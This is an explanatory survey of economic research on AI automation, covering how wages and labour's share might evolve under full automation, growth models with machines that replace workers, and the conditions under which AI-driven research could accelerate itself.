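Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide the inputs differently. Making anything takes physical action and instructions for that action. Hardware performs the action, whether with muscles or a motor, and software supplies the instructions, whether from a brain or a computer program. When someone delivers a parcel, the van and the driver's arms are hardware, while the driver's knowledge of the route and the navigation program are software. The production function is

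Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

where L is people's physical work, K is physical capital (including computers), H is people's mental work and Ψ is digital software. The inputs within each sum can replace each other, but production needs both sums. A van with no directions delivers nothing, and neither do directions with no van.

For most of the industrial era, machines did more and more of the physical work while people did all the thinking. Capital was mostly hardware and labour mostly software, so each new machine increased the need for people to direct it. This could explain why economists usually estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. If computers can also do the thinking, capital supplies both hardware and software, and those estimates no longer apply.

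Growiec and colleagues use "mechanization" for machines replacing physical work, which they date from about 1800, and "automation" for programs replacing mental work, which they date from about 1980. Workers who lost physical jobs in the Industrial Revolution eventually found others, but many of the new jobs required more thinking. So although people often take comfort from that history, we can learn little from it about where people would find work if machines did the thinking as well.

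Their division also bears on who earns the income, because most of it goes to whoever supplies what is scarce. In a farming economy, land and physical work are scarce. In an industrial economy, skilled mental work is scarce, which is why wages and the returns to education rose. If software can copy itself onto every available computer, computing power eventually becomes scarce instead, and its owners receive nearly all the income.

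This last step assumes that programs can do every essential mental task. If a job has two steps and only a person can do the second, the firm needs both the program and the person, however good the program is at the first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same division, finds that human thinking limits output until automation is complete. After that, Growiec writes in *The Hardware-Software Framework* (2025), people would find work only as long as they could compete with AI on price.

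### The fallacy of a fixed amount of work

The amount of work in an economy grows with the number of workers. An immigrant who finds a job doesn't necessarily put someone else out of work, because immigrants also spend their wages and start businesses. People who expect machines to use up all the jobs often assume that an economy has only so much work to do, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy.

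Machines can create work in a similar way. If a household spends $100 a year on shirts and a new machine cuts the cost to $20, the household has $80 to spend on something else. Spending it on haircuts would create work for barbers, while spending it on more machine-made shirts would create hardly any work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a talk by Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, argues that Ricardo missed this source of work when he worried about machinery. Automated goods became cheap, and people spent what they saved on services, which employed more workers. The talk adds that this was not obvious beforehand, since people could have bought more automated goods instead.

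Economists are right to reject the fallacy. There will always be more work, but people won't necessarily do it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines an economy with a hundred AI workers for every person and an unemployment rate of 1 percent, where all the unemployed are people, so virtually no person has a job. That economy has no shortage of work, and no economic principle rules it out.

New kinds of jobs may not help either. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks jobs down into very small tasks and argues that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of these tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

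### What comparative advantage guarantees

A better argument for the future of work also comes from Ricardo. People have a comparative advantage in whatever work requires them to give up the least of other work, even if someone else is better at everything. Both sides can then gain by specialising and trading.

Suppose that in an hour a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals, while an AI system with a robot can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals. The AI system is more productive at both tasks, but it gives up 5 reports for every meal it cooks. The person gives up only half a report per meal, and so has a comparative advantage in cooking.

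If the number of machines is fixed and all of them are busy, the person's labour is valuable. When the person spends an hour cooking 2 meals, they free six minutes of machine time, in which the machine can write 10 reports. The machine's owner would gain by giving the person anything less than 10 reports for that hour, and the person would gain by accepting anything more than the 1 report they could write alone.

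Now suppose that anyone can add machines at a cost of c dollars per hour. A machine can cook a meal for c/20, and competition pushes the price of cooking down to that. Cooking 2 meals an hour then earns the person 2 × c/20, or c/10, while writing reports would earn only c/100. So the person earns at most c/10 an hour, because at any higher wage a machine would be cheaper.

| Cost of a machine-hour | The person's hourly wage | What the wage buys from machines | Hours of work to pay $500 in rent |
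|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | 10 reports or 2 meals | 50 |
| $1 | $0.10 | 10 reports or 2 meals | 5,000 |
| $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 reports or 2 meals | 50,000 |

As machines get cheaper, the wage falls, but the prices of the things machines make fall too, and the person can still buy just as many of them. The rent does not fall, because machines can't make more land. A month has only about 730 hours, so at a wage of 10 cents an hour nobody could earn more than about $73 a month, which is too little to pay the rent.

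The table is too optimistic about meals because it leaves out the ingredients, which need land and energy. If the ingredients for a meal cost $1 and a machine-hour also costs $1, a meal costs $1.05, of which 5 cents is machine time. The person, who can cook 2 meals an hour, would earn 10 cents an hour and have to work ten and a half hours to buy one.

The person's comparative advantage stays the same throughout this example. It determines which work the person should do, but the pay depends on the price of machine time. Korinek makes a similar point in reply to people who think comparative advantage makes workers safe. Trade leaves both sides better off than not trading, but the terms of trade (how much each side gets for what it sells) can keep getting worse for one of them. He adds that prices can't all fall relative to each other. If computers, robots and human work become relatively cheap,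 housing, energy and food may become relatively expensive.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks the intuitions about labour and manufactured goods could be reconciled if the price of human work collapsed but the price of manufactured goods fell even faster. People would then live in luxury by today's standards, except in things like housing. This would be good for people who already own a home and bad for those who don't.

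### Wages that follow the cost of computing

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) obtains the same result for a whole economy. In its model, AGI means that a finite amount of computing is enough to replace a person in any kind of work, and the amount of computing keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy or food, is a "bottleneck" because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality or the arts, is "supplementary" because the economy can grow without more of it.

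Restrepo proves that computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did some essential task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and at some point it would become worthwhile to use computing for that task. This is compatible with comparative advantage, even though that principle suggests that people and computers should specialise. Similarly, a large country that trades with a tiny one may have to make both goods for itself, and its costs then set their prices.

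Once computers do all the bottleneck work, and if they do the rest as well, output is

Y = A × (computing power + the computing power that would replace all workers)

and each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them. In the earlier example, an hour of cooking saves a tenth of a machine-hour, so the worker earns a tenth of what a machine-hour is worth. Workers who do supplementary work that computers have not taken over earn even less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise a firm would replace them.

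The wage settles at a fixed level while computing keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, each worth a tenth of a machine, so that together they are worth 100 machines. If the town also has 100 machines, workers earn half of its income. With 900 machines they earn 10 percent, and with 9,900 they earn 1 percent, although each worker's wage is the same in all three cases.

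This could take a long time in practice. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. If replacing people took as much computing as their brains do, the world's computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 33 to 46 years. The change could happen much sooner if AI needs less computing than a brain or if firms build computers faster.

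*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, also suggests a slow decline in labour's share. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are very hard for computers. The reply assumes that physical work takes far more computing to replace than mental work. In its main example, labour's share stays at about half for a long time after computers take over the mental work, then reaches zero by year 100 because computing keeps growing. The length of the delay depends on how much more computing physical work turns out to need.

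### Whether workers end up better or worse off

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. So if firms outside the zone paid them less than that, they could do better by moving there.

This works only if the workers don't need anything that the AI economy also needs. Restrepo acknowledges that if they need a scarce resource such as land, they will have to bid against AI firms for it. He replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but workers who own no land would get none of the land income. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal while others gained.

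Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier conclusion because the workers in their model start out with machines. Every unit of output requires many different tasks, and machines can do a share Φ of them. With their assumption of an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

as long as labour is scarce. They start with A = 0.5, capital of 4.6, labour of 1 and machines that can do 61 percent of tasks. The table shows what happens to wages from there, taking the wage as the output that an extra unit of labour would add.

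| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.67 | 37% |
| 100% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 10% |

If capital stays the same, more automation reduces wages because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. But if capital doubles while people still do a fifth of the tasks, wages end up higher than they started because the extra machinery makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With capital of 4.6, the wage falls to 0.50 once machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. Adding capital can raise it again as long as some tasks still need people, but once machines can do every task, the wage stays at 0.50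 no matter how much capital is added.

That 0.50 is also what a worker in this model would produce by doing every task by hand. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is therefore compatible with Restrepo's minimum, which is based on an economy without computers. Today's workers earn more than they could by hand because production with machines still requires their labour. They could lose that advantage, nearly two thirds of the wage in this example, without falling below Restrepo's minimum.

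Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
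| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but never everything | Not a single rate | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the fourth scenario, wages recover because capital catches up while some tasks still need people. The recovery therefore depends on whether very hard tasks ever run out. Korinek and Suh point out that a human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that these tasks will run out. But they add that society could refuse to automate some tasks, which would have the same effect on wages as machines being unable to do them.

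The growth rate of 18 percent depends heavily on how productive capital is assumed to be. It equals (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, where 0.5 is the output from each unit of capital, 0.04 is how impatient people are, 0.10 is how fast capital wears out, and 2 is how strongly people prefer to keep their spending even over time. If a unit of capital produced only 0.3, growth would be 8 percent. The wage collapse is more robust, because Korinek and Suh show that it follows from full automation no matter how much people save.

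Two of their extensions change what happens after the collapse. If machines also do research, A rises and so does everyone's pay, including workers'. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages keep falling as machines multiply. For example, if the fixed input receives 10 percent of income, a hundredfold increase in machines and workers together cuts the wage by a further 37 percent.

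### Reasons why wages might last

People will keep some earning power as long as computing is scarce, because a firm that uses a machine for one job can't use it for another. In the cooking example, if a shortage of machines raised the rent on a machine-hour from $1 to $100, the person's wage would rise from 10 cents to $10. This protection lasts only as long as the shortage. Korinek notes that a leading AI chip cost about $60,000 in 2024, partly because few factories could make it, and expects the same computing power to become much cheaper. A shortage of land or energy would last longer, but people need those too, so it would raise their cost of living as well as the cost of the machines they compete with.

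Several other protections for workers are probably temporary. Firms need time to build and install machines, and some skills exist only in the heads of people who practise them. The law requires judges and company officers to be human. Customers may trust a doctor more than a program even if the doctor only passes on the program's diagnosis, a role Korinek calls a "human veneer". He expects most of these obstacles to fade as machines get cheaper, younger customers get used to them and lawmakers change the rules.

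Work that people value because a person does it could last much longer. Korinek's examples include ballet, football, religious services and childcare. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that chess tournaments are still mostly for human players even though computers are unbeatable. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep rising if there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", even after machines can technically do everything.

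Restrepo doubts that only humans can provide the human touch. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was always available. If enough computing can always replace a human therapist, the cost of that computing limits what the human can charge.

Restrepo's argument is convincing for services that people buy for their results, and many patients probably do go to therapy for the results. But a computer can't give chess fans a human champion, however much computing power it has. Where people want a human to do the work, Restrepo's premise that computing can replace every kind of work is false, so his limit on wages doesn't apply. If people always spent 5 percent of their income on such work, labour's share could not fall below 5 percent, and total pay would grow as fast as the economy.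 That pay might support most workers or only a few stars.

Byrnes also objects that when people hire each other, they only pass money around among themselves. If they buy food and other goods from AI firms, their money gradually runs out unless they have other income, such as dividends or government payments. Nostalgic jobs can therefore spread income from people who own machines to people who don't, but they can't replace that income.

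### What labour markets have shown so far

The long-run American data fit the hardware–software account fairly well. Growiec and colleagues estimate that digital software grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, people's mental work by 2.8 percent and their physical work by 0.8 percent. Mental work rose from about 58 to 64 percent of all labour. But more than a third of labour was still physical in 2019, even after two centuries of mechanization. The estimates are rough because the researchers measured how much thinking each occupation requires at only one point in time, so the figures include the effect of people moving between occupations but not changes within them.

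Labour's share of income has also fallen in many countries since the 1980s, as these models would predict if automation were speeding up. Studies that Growiec and colleagues cite find that profits, market concentration and firms' power to raise prices increased over the same period. Any of these could also reduce labour's share, so the fall is weak evidence about automation.

Early experiments with generative AI, using systems from about 2023, measured how much people got done with AI as a tool. Korinek cites one in which programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56 percent faster, and others in which less experienced workers gained more than experts. He takes the second result as an early sign that expertise is losing its value. But the experiments did not show what happens to pay or employment once every firm has the same tool, or once AI can do the work without the worker.

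Average pay can also be misleading. A commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that average hourly earnings in the United States jumped during the Covid pandemic, apparently because so many low-paid workers stopped working and dropped out of the average. If AI replaced junior staff first, average pay could rise for the same reason, even as fewer people had jobs.

Even with accurate figures, we could not tell whether wages will last, because wages can grow healthily for a time and then collapse. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they fall. Restrepo finds that the pattern depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms replace workers gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay in an occupation can hold up until a program can do the occupation's last remaining task, and then drop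 at once.

Prices might give an earlier warning than average wages. If workers are becoming replaceable in the way these models describe, the cost of having AI do an entire job, including checking its work and correcting its mistakes, should fall below the wage in that occupation. Pay for new hires should then start to fall with the cost of computing. If pay stays up long after AI becomes cheaper, something is protecting the workers, such as a law, employers who are slow to change or customers who prefer a person.

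## Diminishing returns and machines that improve themselves

In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, once machines can do every task, the economy keeps growing at 18 percent a year just by building more of them. Economists are used to seeing this kind of growth slow down. A country that saves heavily and installs machines quickly may grow fast for a few decades, but each new machine adds less than the one before.

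The standard explanation is the Solow model, which Robert Solow published three decades before his remark about computers. People save a fixed share of output and turn it into capital, while a fixed share of the existing capital wears out each year:

growth of capital = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation rate

Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and each worker's output is the cube root of the capital they work with.

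| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Output / capital | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 11.2 | 2.24 | 0.20 | 0% |

Growth stops when all saving goes toward replacing worn-out machines. Saving twice as much would raise the final level of output by about 41 percent, but growth would still stop unless technology kept improving. If technology makes workers 2 percent more effective every year, capital and output eventually grow by 2 percent a year too. A year's output is then worth about 28 percent of the capital stock.

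### Growth when machines replace workers

If machines can also do the workers' jobs, capital no longer has diminishing returns. Output is then proportional to capital, Y = aK, and the growth rate is

saving rate × a − depreciation rate

Trammell and Korinek interpret *a* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With the same saving and depreciation as before, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year if *a* is one third, 20 percent if *a* is 1, and 30 percent if *a* is 1.4. Full automation removes the reason for growth to slow, but we can't tell from automation alone whether growth will be 3 percent or 30 percent.

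*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that enough computing hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. In its model, if people save 20 percent of output, growth would be about 30 percent a year at that cost and about 18 percent at twice that cost. The cost estimate leaves out the robot body that a machine would need to lay bricks, but it also assumes that chips never get cheaper.

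In an older model by Hanson, which Trammell and Korinek describe, the cost of capital halves every two years. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year while people do the work, and by 45 percent a year once falling costs make it worthwhile to build machines that do it instead.

Land and other natural resources bring back diminishing returns, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek report that these resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If their share is 5 percent and technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1/0.05, or 20 percent a year. The same improvement produces growth of 1.5 percent a year in an economy where capital receives a third of income and the number of workers is fixed.

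But the long run could be decades away. Suppose output is a third of capital when full automation begins, with saving and depreciation as before. Growth then starts at about 4 percent a year and takes about 55 years to reach 8 percent. It could rise much sooner if technology improved faster than 1 percent a year, and that depends on research.

### How ideas are produced

Growth economists describe research with the equation that Coey examined, in which A now stands for the stock of ideas:

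new ideas per year = q × R^λ × A^φ

As before, R is research effort, λ measures how strongly effort affects the output of new ideas, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Economists usually put λ below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort produces about 52 percent more new ideas. If φ is 0.5, an economy with four times as many ideas finds new ones twice as fast, but its stock of ideas grows at half the percentage rate.

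When people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grows by 4 percent a year, ideas eventually grow by λ × 4/(1 − φ) percent a year. With λ at 0.6, that is 4.8 percent if φ is 0.5 and 3 percent if φ is 0.2. If ideas grew faster than this for a while, the difficulty of finding new ones would rise faster than research effort, and growth would fall back to this rate.

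AI could make R depend on A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual reasoning. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, then each time A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

new ideas per year = constant × A^(λ + φ)

As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ + φ is above 1 and falls if the sum is below 1. The loop from people to ideas that Davidson described works the same way, with people in place of chips. The next table compares two cases in which the first doubling of A takes one year.

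| | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Time for the tenth doubling if R rises with A | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| Time for all ten doublings if R rises with A | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| Time for all ten doublings if R stays fixed | 75 years | 344 years |

With φ at 0.5, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last, and A would become infinite after about 15 years. With φ at 0.2, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, so progress slows, but A still grows a thousandfold in 20 years instead of 344 years. A loop too weak to make progress accelerate could therefore still transform the economy.

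Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. He treats the infinite value as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date. One candidate is the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. If designing, training and testing a new AI system always took at least three months, there could be at most four rounds a year, and A could not become infinite in finite time. Growth could still speed up if each round brought a larger improvement than the last.

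### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The condition λ + φ > 1 is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio is easier to estimate than either parameter, because it is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates it at about one third for the American economy as a whole. The number of researchers has grown greatly over the past century while the growth rate has hardly changed, so each percentage point of growth now takes far more research.

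Trammell and Korinek discuss several other estimates, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects more for software.

| Field | Doublings of A per doubling of research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.3 | |
| American economy, corrected for researchers' ability | 0.6 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI software in use | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
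| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chips | 5 | |

The corrected figure for the American economy accounts for a fall in researchers' average ability as more people entered the profession. It may apply better to AI, because a laboratory can run many copies of its best system without lowering average ability.

The ratio is highest for the technologies that AI depends on, so AI progress could still accelerate even though ideas in general get harder to find. But the estimates for these technologies may be too high. The figure of 5 for chip research includes gains that came from discoveries in other industries. AI researchers have had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments, so an estimate based only on the number of researchers includes some progress that was due to better chips.

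### Loops that reinforce each other

If the ratio is one third and AI automates research but not production, Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth would rise only from a third to half of the population's growth rate. Growth could still be rapid at first. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The estimate of 10 million assumes the same 10^15 operations per second for a human brain. At 10^17, in the middle of the range that Restrepo cites, the chips could run only 100,000.

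Automating production as well makes a much larger difference, because extra output can then pay for machines that do both kinds of work. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if

capital's exponent in production + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

An exponent of one third means that 1 percent more capital adds a third of a percent to output. Adding Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 gives about 0.65 in an economy where people still do most of the producing. If machines do all the work and land accounts for the remaining 5 percent, capital's exponent rises to 0.95 and the sum to 1.27. Growth accelerates only in the second economy, where the sum exceeds 1, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both.

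*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research fields that help each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in that field by 0.7 percent and in the other by 0.4 percent. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates.

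Their general condition is that these links between fields, together with the loop in which higher output funds more research, must outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of research and production elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Even very limited automation outside software can therefore matter a great deal. The six-year figure assumes that recent trends continue far beyond the data, so it is much less reliable than the general condition.

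### Whether AI's own loop is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop would just sustain itself if those points doubled research effort and doubling the effort doubled efficiency again. Each point would then have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

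Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it released its coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point. They conclude that progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the loop is getting stronger.

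The 9 percent figure may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of what research needs. If their work accounted for a third of research inputs, the effect on total research effort would be about 3 percent per point. But the figure may be too low for recent progress, because it is an average over more than a year. If productivity had gone from double to quadruple during the last four points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Only the laboratories have the data to settle this.

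Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, meaning how much of that work each chip can do. In his model both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

He estimates that capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as it needs to, and efficiency only 1.07 times as fast. When he varies his inputs across the published estimates, 49 percent of his simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns that this is not the probability that an acceleration will happen, because those estimates mostly describe past AI development. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. We would therefore learn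 more from better measurements of efficiency than from further measurements of what AI can do.

### Computing power, experiments and factories

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be an important omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, rather than final training runs, used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. If a laboratory can run only 100 large experiments a month, having a thousand times as many AI researchers would help it choose them more carefully but not run more of them. In the extreme case, R would stay fixed as A rose, and the ten doublings in the earlier example would take 75 years again.

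It is unclear how close the real case is to that extreme. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, unless researchers have to test their ideas on the largest systems.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, find that recent improvements in training methods helped large systems more than small ones. AI researchers could therefore discover excellent methods that bring little benefit until firms build more data centres. But large systems may have gained more because laboratories expected computing power to keep growing and looked for methods that suited large systems. If so, laboratories might find methods that need less computing power once they had a reason to look.

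Research may also be hard to divide among a very large number of workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. If experiment B depends on the result of experiment A, nobody can start B early. In the equation, λ would fall as R rose, so a value measured on thousands of human researchers would be too high for billions of AI ones. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, probably with a delay. AI systems may also work together better than people do, which could make λ higher for them than for human researchers.

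*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies a shortage of training data as another possible limit. Much of what people know comes from doing a job and has never been written down. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems might have to collect this knowledge from the economy as it operates, in which case their progress could not get far ahead of output.

Profits could also limit research. A firm that invents something earns money from it until a rival invents something better. Trammell and Korinek point out that if inventions arrived ever faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, so firms would have less reason to pay for the next one. This could hold back growth even if research were easy.

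Software can spread to every data centre in a day, but chips, power stations and robots take much longer to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Slow construction doesn't necessarily prevent fast growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is only slightly lower if investments take a few years to become productive.

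AI could also speed up AI research while growth in the rest of the economy stayed close to normal. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Making AI software more efficient is partly work of this kind, unlike caring for patients or running a building site. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold the work back.

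### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The reports from 2026 show that AI does much more of the laboratories' work than before, but not how much this has sped up progress. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures mostly measure what goes into research, and an eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in progress, because code is easier to produce than good ideas.

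AI models' performance on tests of research ability is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview and OpenAI published with GPT-5.5. The models generally did better than people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but the models had a low success rate on complex debugging problems.

If AI were speeding up research, the efficiency of AI software should be growing faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of this growth. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two thirds each year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho estimated that it fell by nine tenths a year. But the first figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage of training, while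 the second covers improvements at every stage, so the gap between them is not evidence of a speed-up. Outsiders are also unsure how much computing power the laboratories have used to train models since 2024.

In *Forecasting the impacts of AI R&D acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experts and superforecasters how likely effective compute was to be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters gave 8 percent.

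Jack Clark of Anthropic made a different prediction in May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. He gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and it could come true whether or not λ + φ is above 1. A laboratory could replace all its researchers with AI in 2028, make much faster progress for several years, and then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

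## Bottlenecks and how much they slow growth

Even if AI speeds up AI research, the rest of the economy still has to turn better software into more goods and services. Most of these take many complementary tasks to produce, so more of one task is worth little without more of the others. A restaurant with unlimited free cooking still needs ingredients, tables and people to clear them. Economists call the tasks that limit output bottlenecks or weak links. Conversable Economist explains that Michael Kremer's 1993 version of the theory is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal that became brittle in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

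### What free tasks are worth

Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all spending become free and unlimited, while everything else stays as it was. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, and σ is below 1, output grows by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This follows from the production function in the first section, written with one term for each task. When σ is below 1, each term has a negative exponent, so it shrinks towards zero as its task becomes plentiful. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals its task's share of spending. Unlimited supply therefore removes a fraction s of the total and leaves 1 − s, and solving for output gives the formula.

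If half of all spending goes on tasks that become free, output grows by these factors:

| Elasticity between tasks | Nothing else changes | Freed workers and machines move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |

In the middle column, the workers and machines that used to do the free tasks are idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as those already there, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as much labour and capital, and output rises by that factor again. So when tasks are poor substitutes, most of the gain from automation depends on what the displaced workers do next.

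Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. The formula gives that answer when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the preferred value is 0.3, which gives a gain of 0.9 percent.

Their more ambitious example is free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they estimate that output would rise by 18 percent (the formula gives 19). Conversable Economist also reports 19 percent from Jones's published essay, but cognitive work is half of all inputs in that essay, which fits an elasticity of 0.2. In both calculations, the former cognitive workers stay idle. If they could all move into physical work and do it equally well, the amount of physical labour would double. With the same machines and σ at 0.3, output would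 then rise by 48 percent.

The gain from free cognitive work would be 50 percent if σ were 0.5 and 238 percent if it were 0.75, so the argument for modest effects depends on a low σ. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can respond to high wages by automating another task, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

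They also point out that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has become vastly more plentiful. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have kept rising as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers that did calculations for people, but we can't infer from it how well AI will substitute for people.

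### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti measured the effect of automation on productivity in American private business from 1950 to 2023, in agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and in four other industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker. The switch itself saves nothing at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does:

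TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

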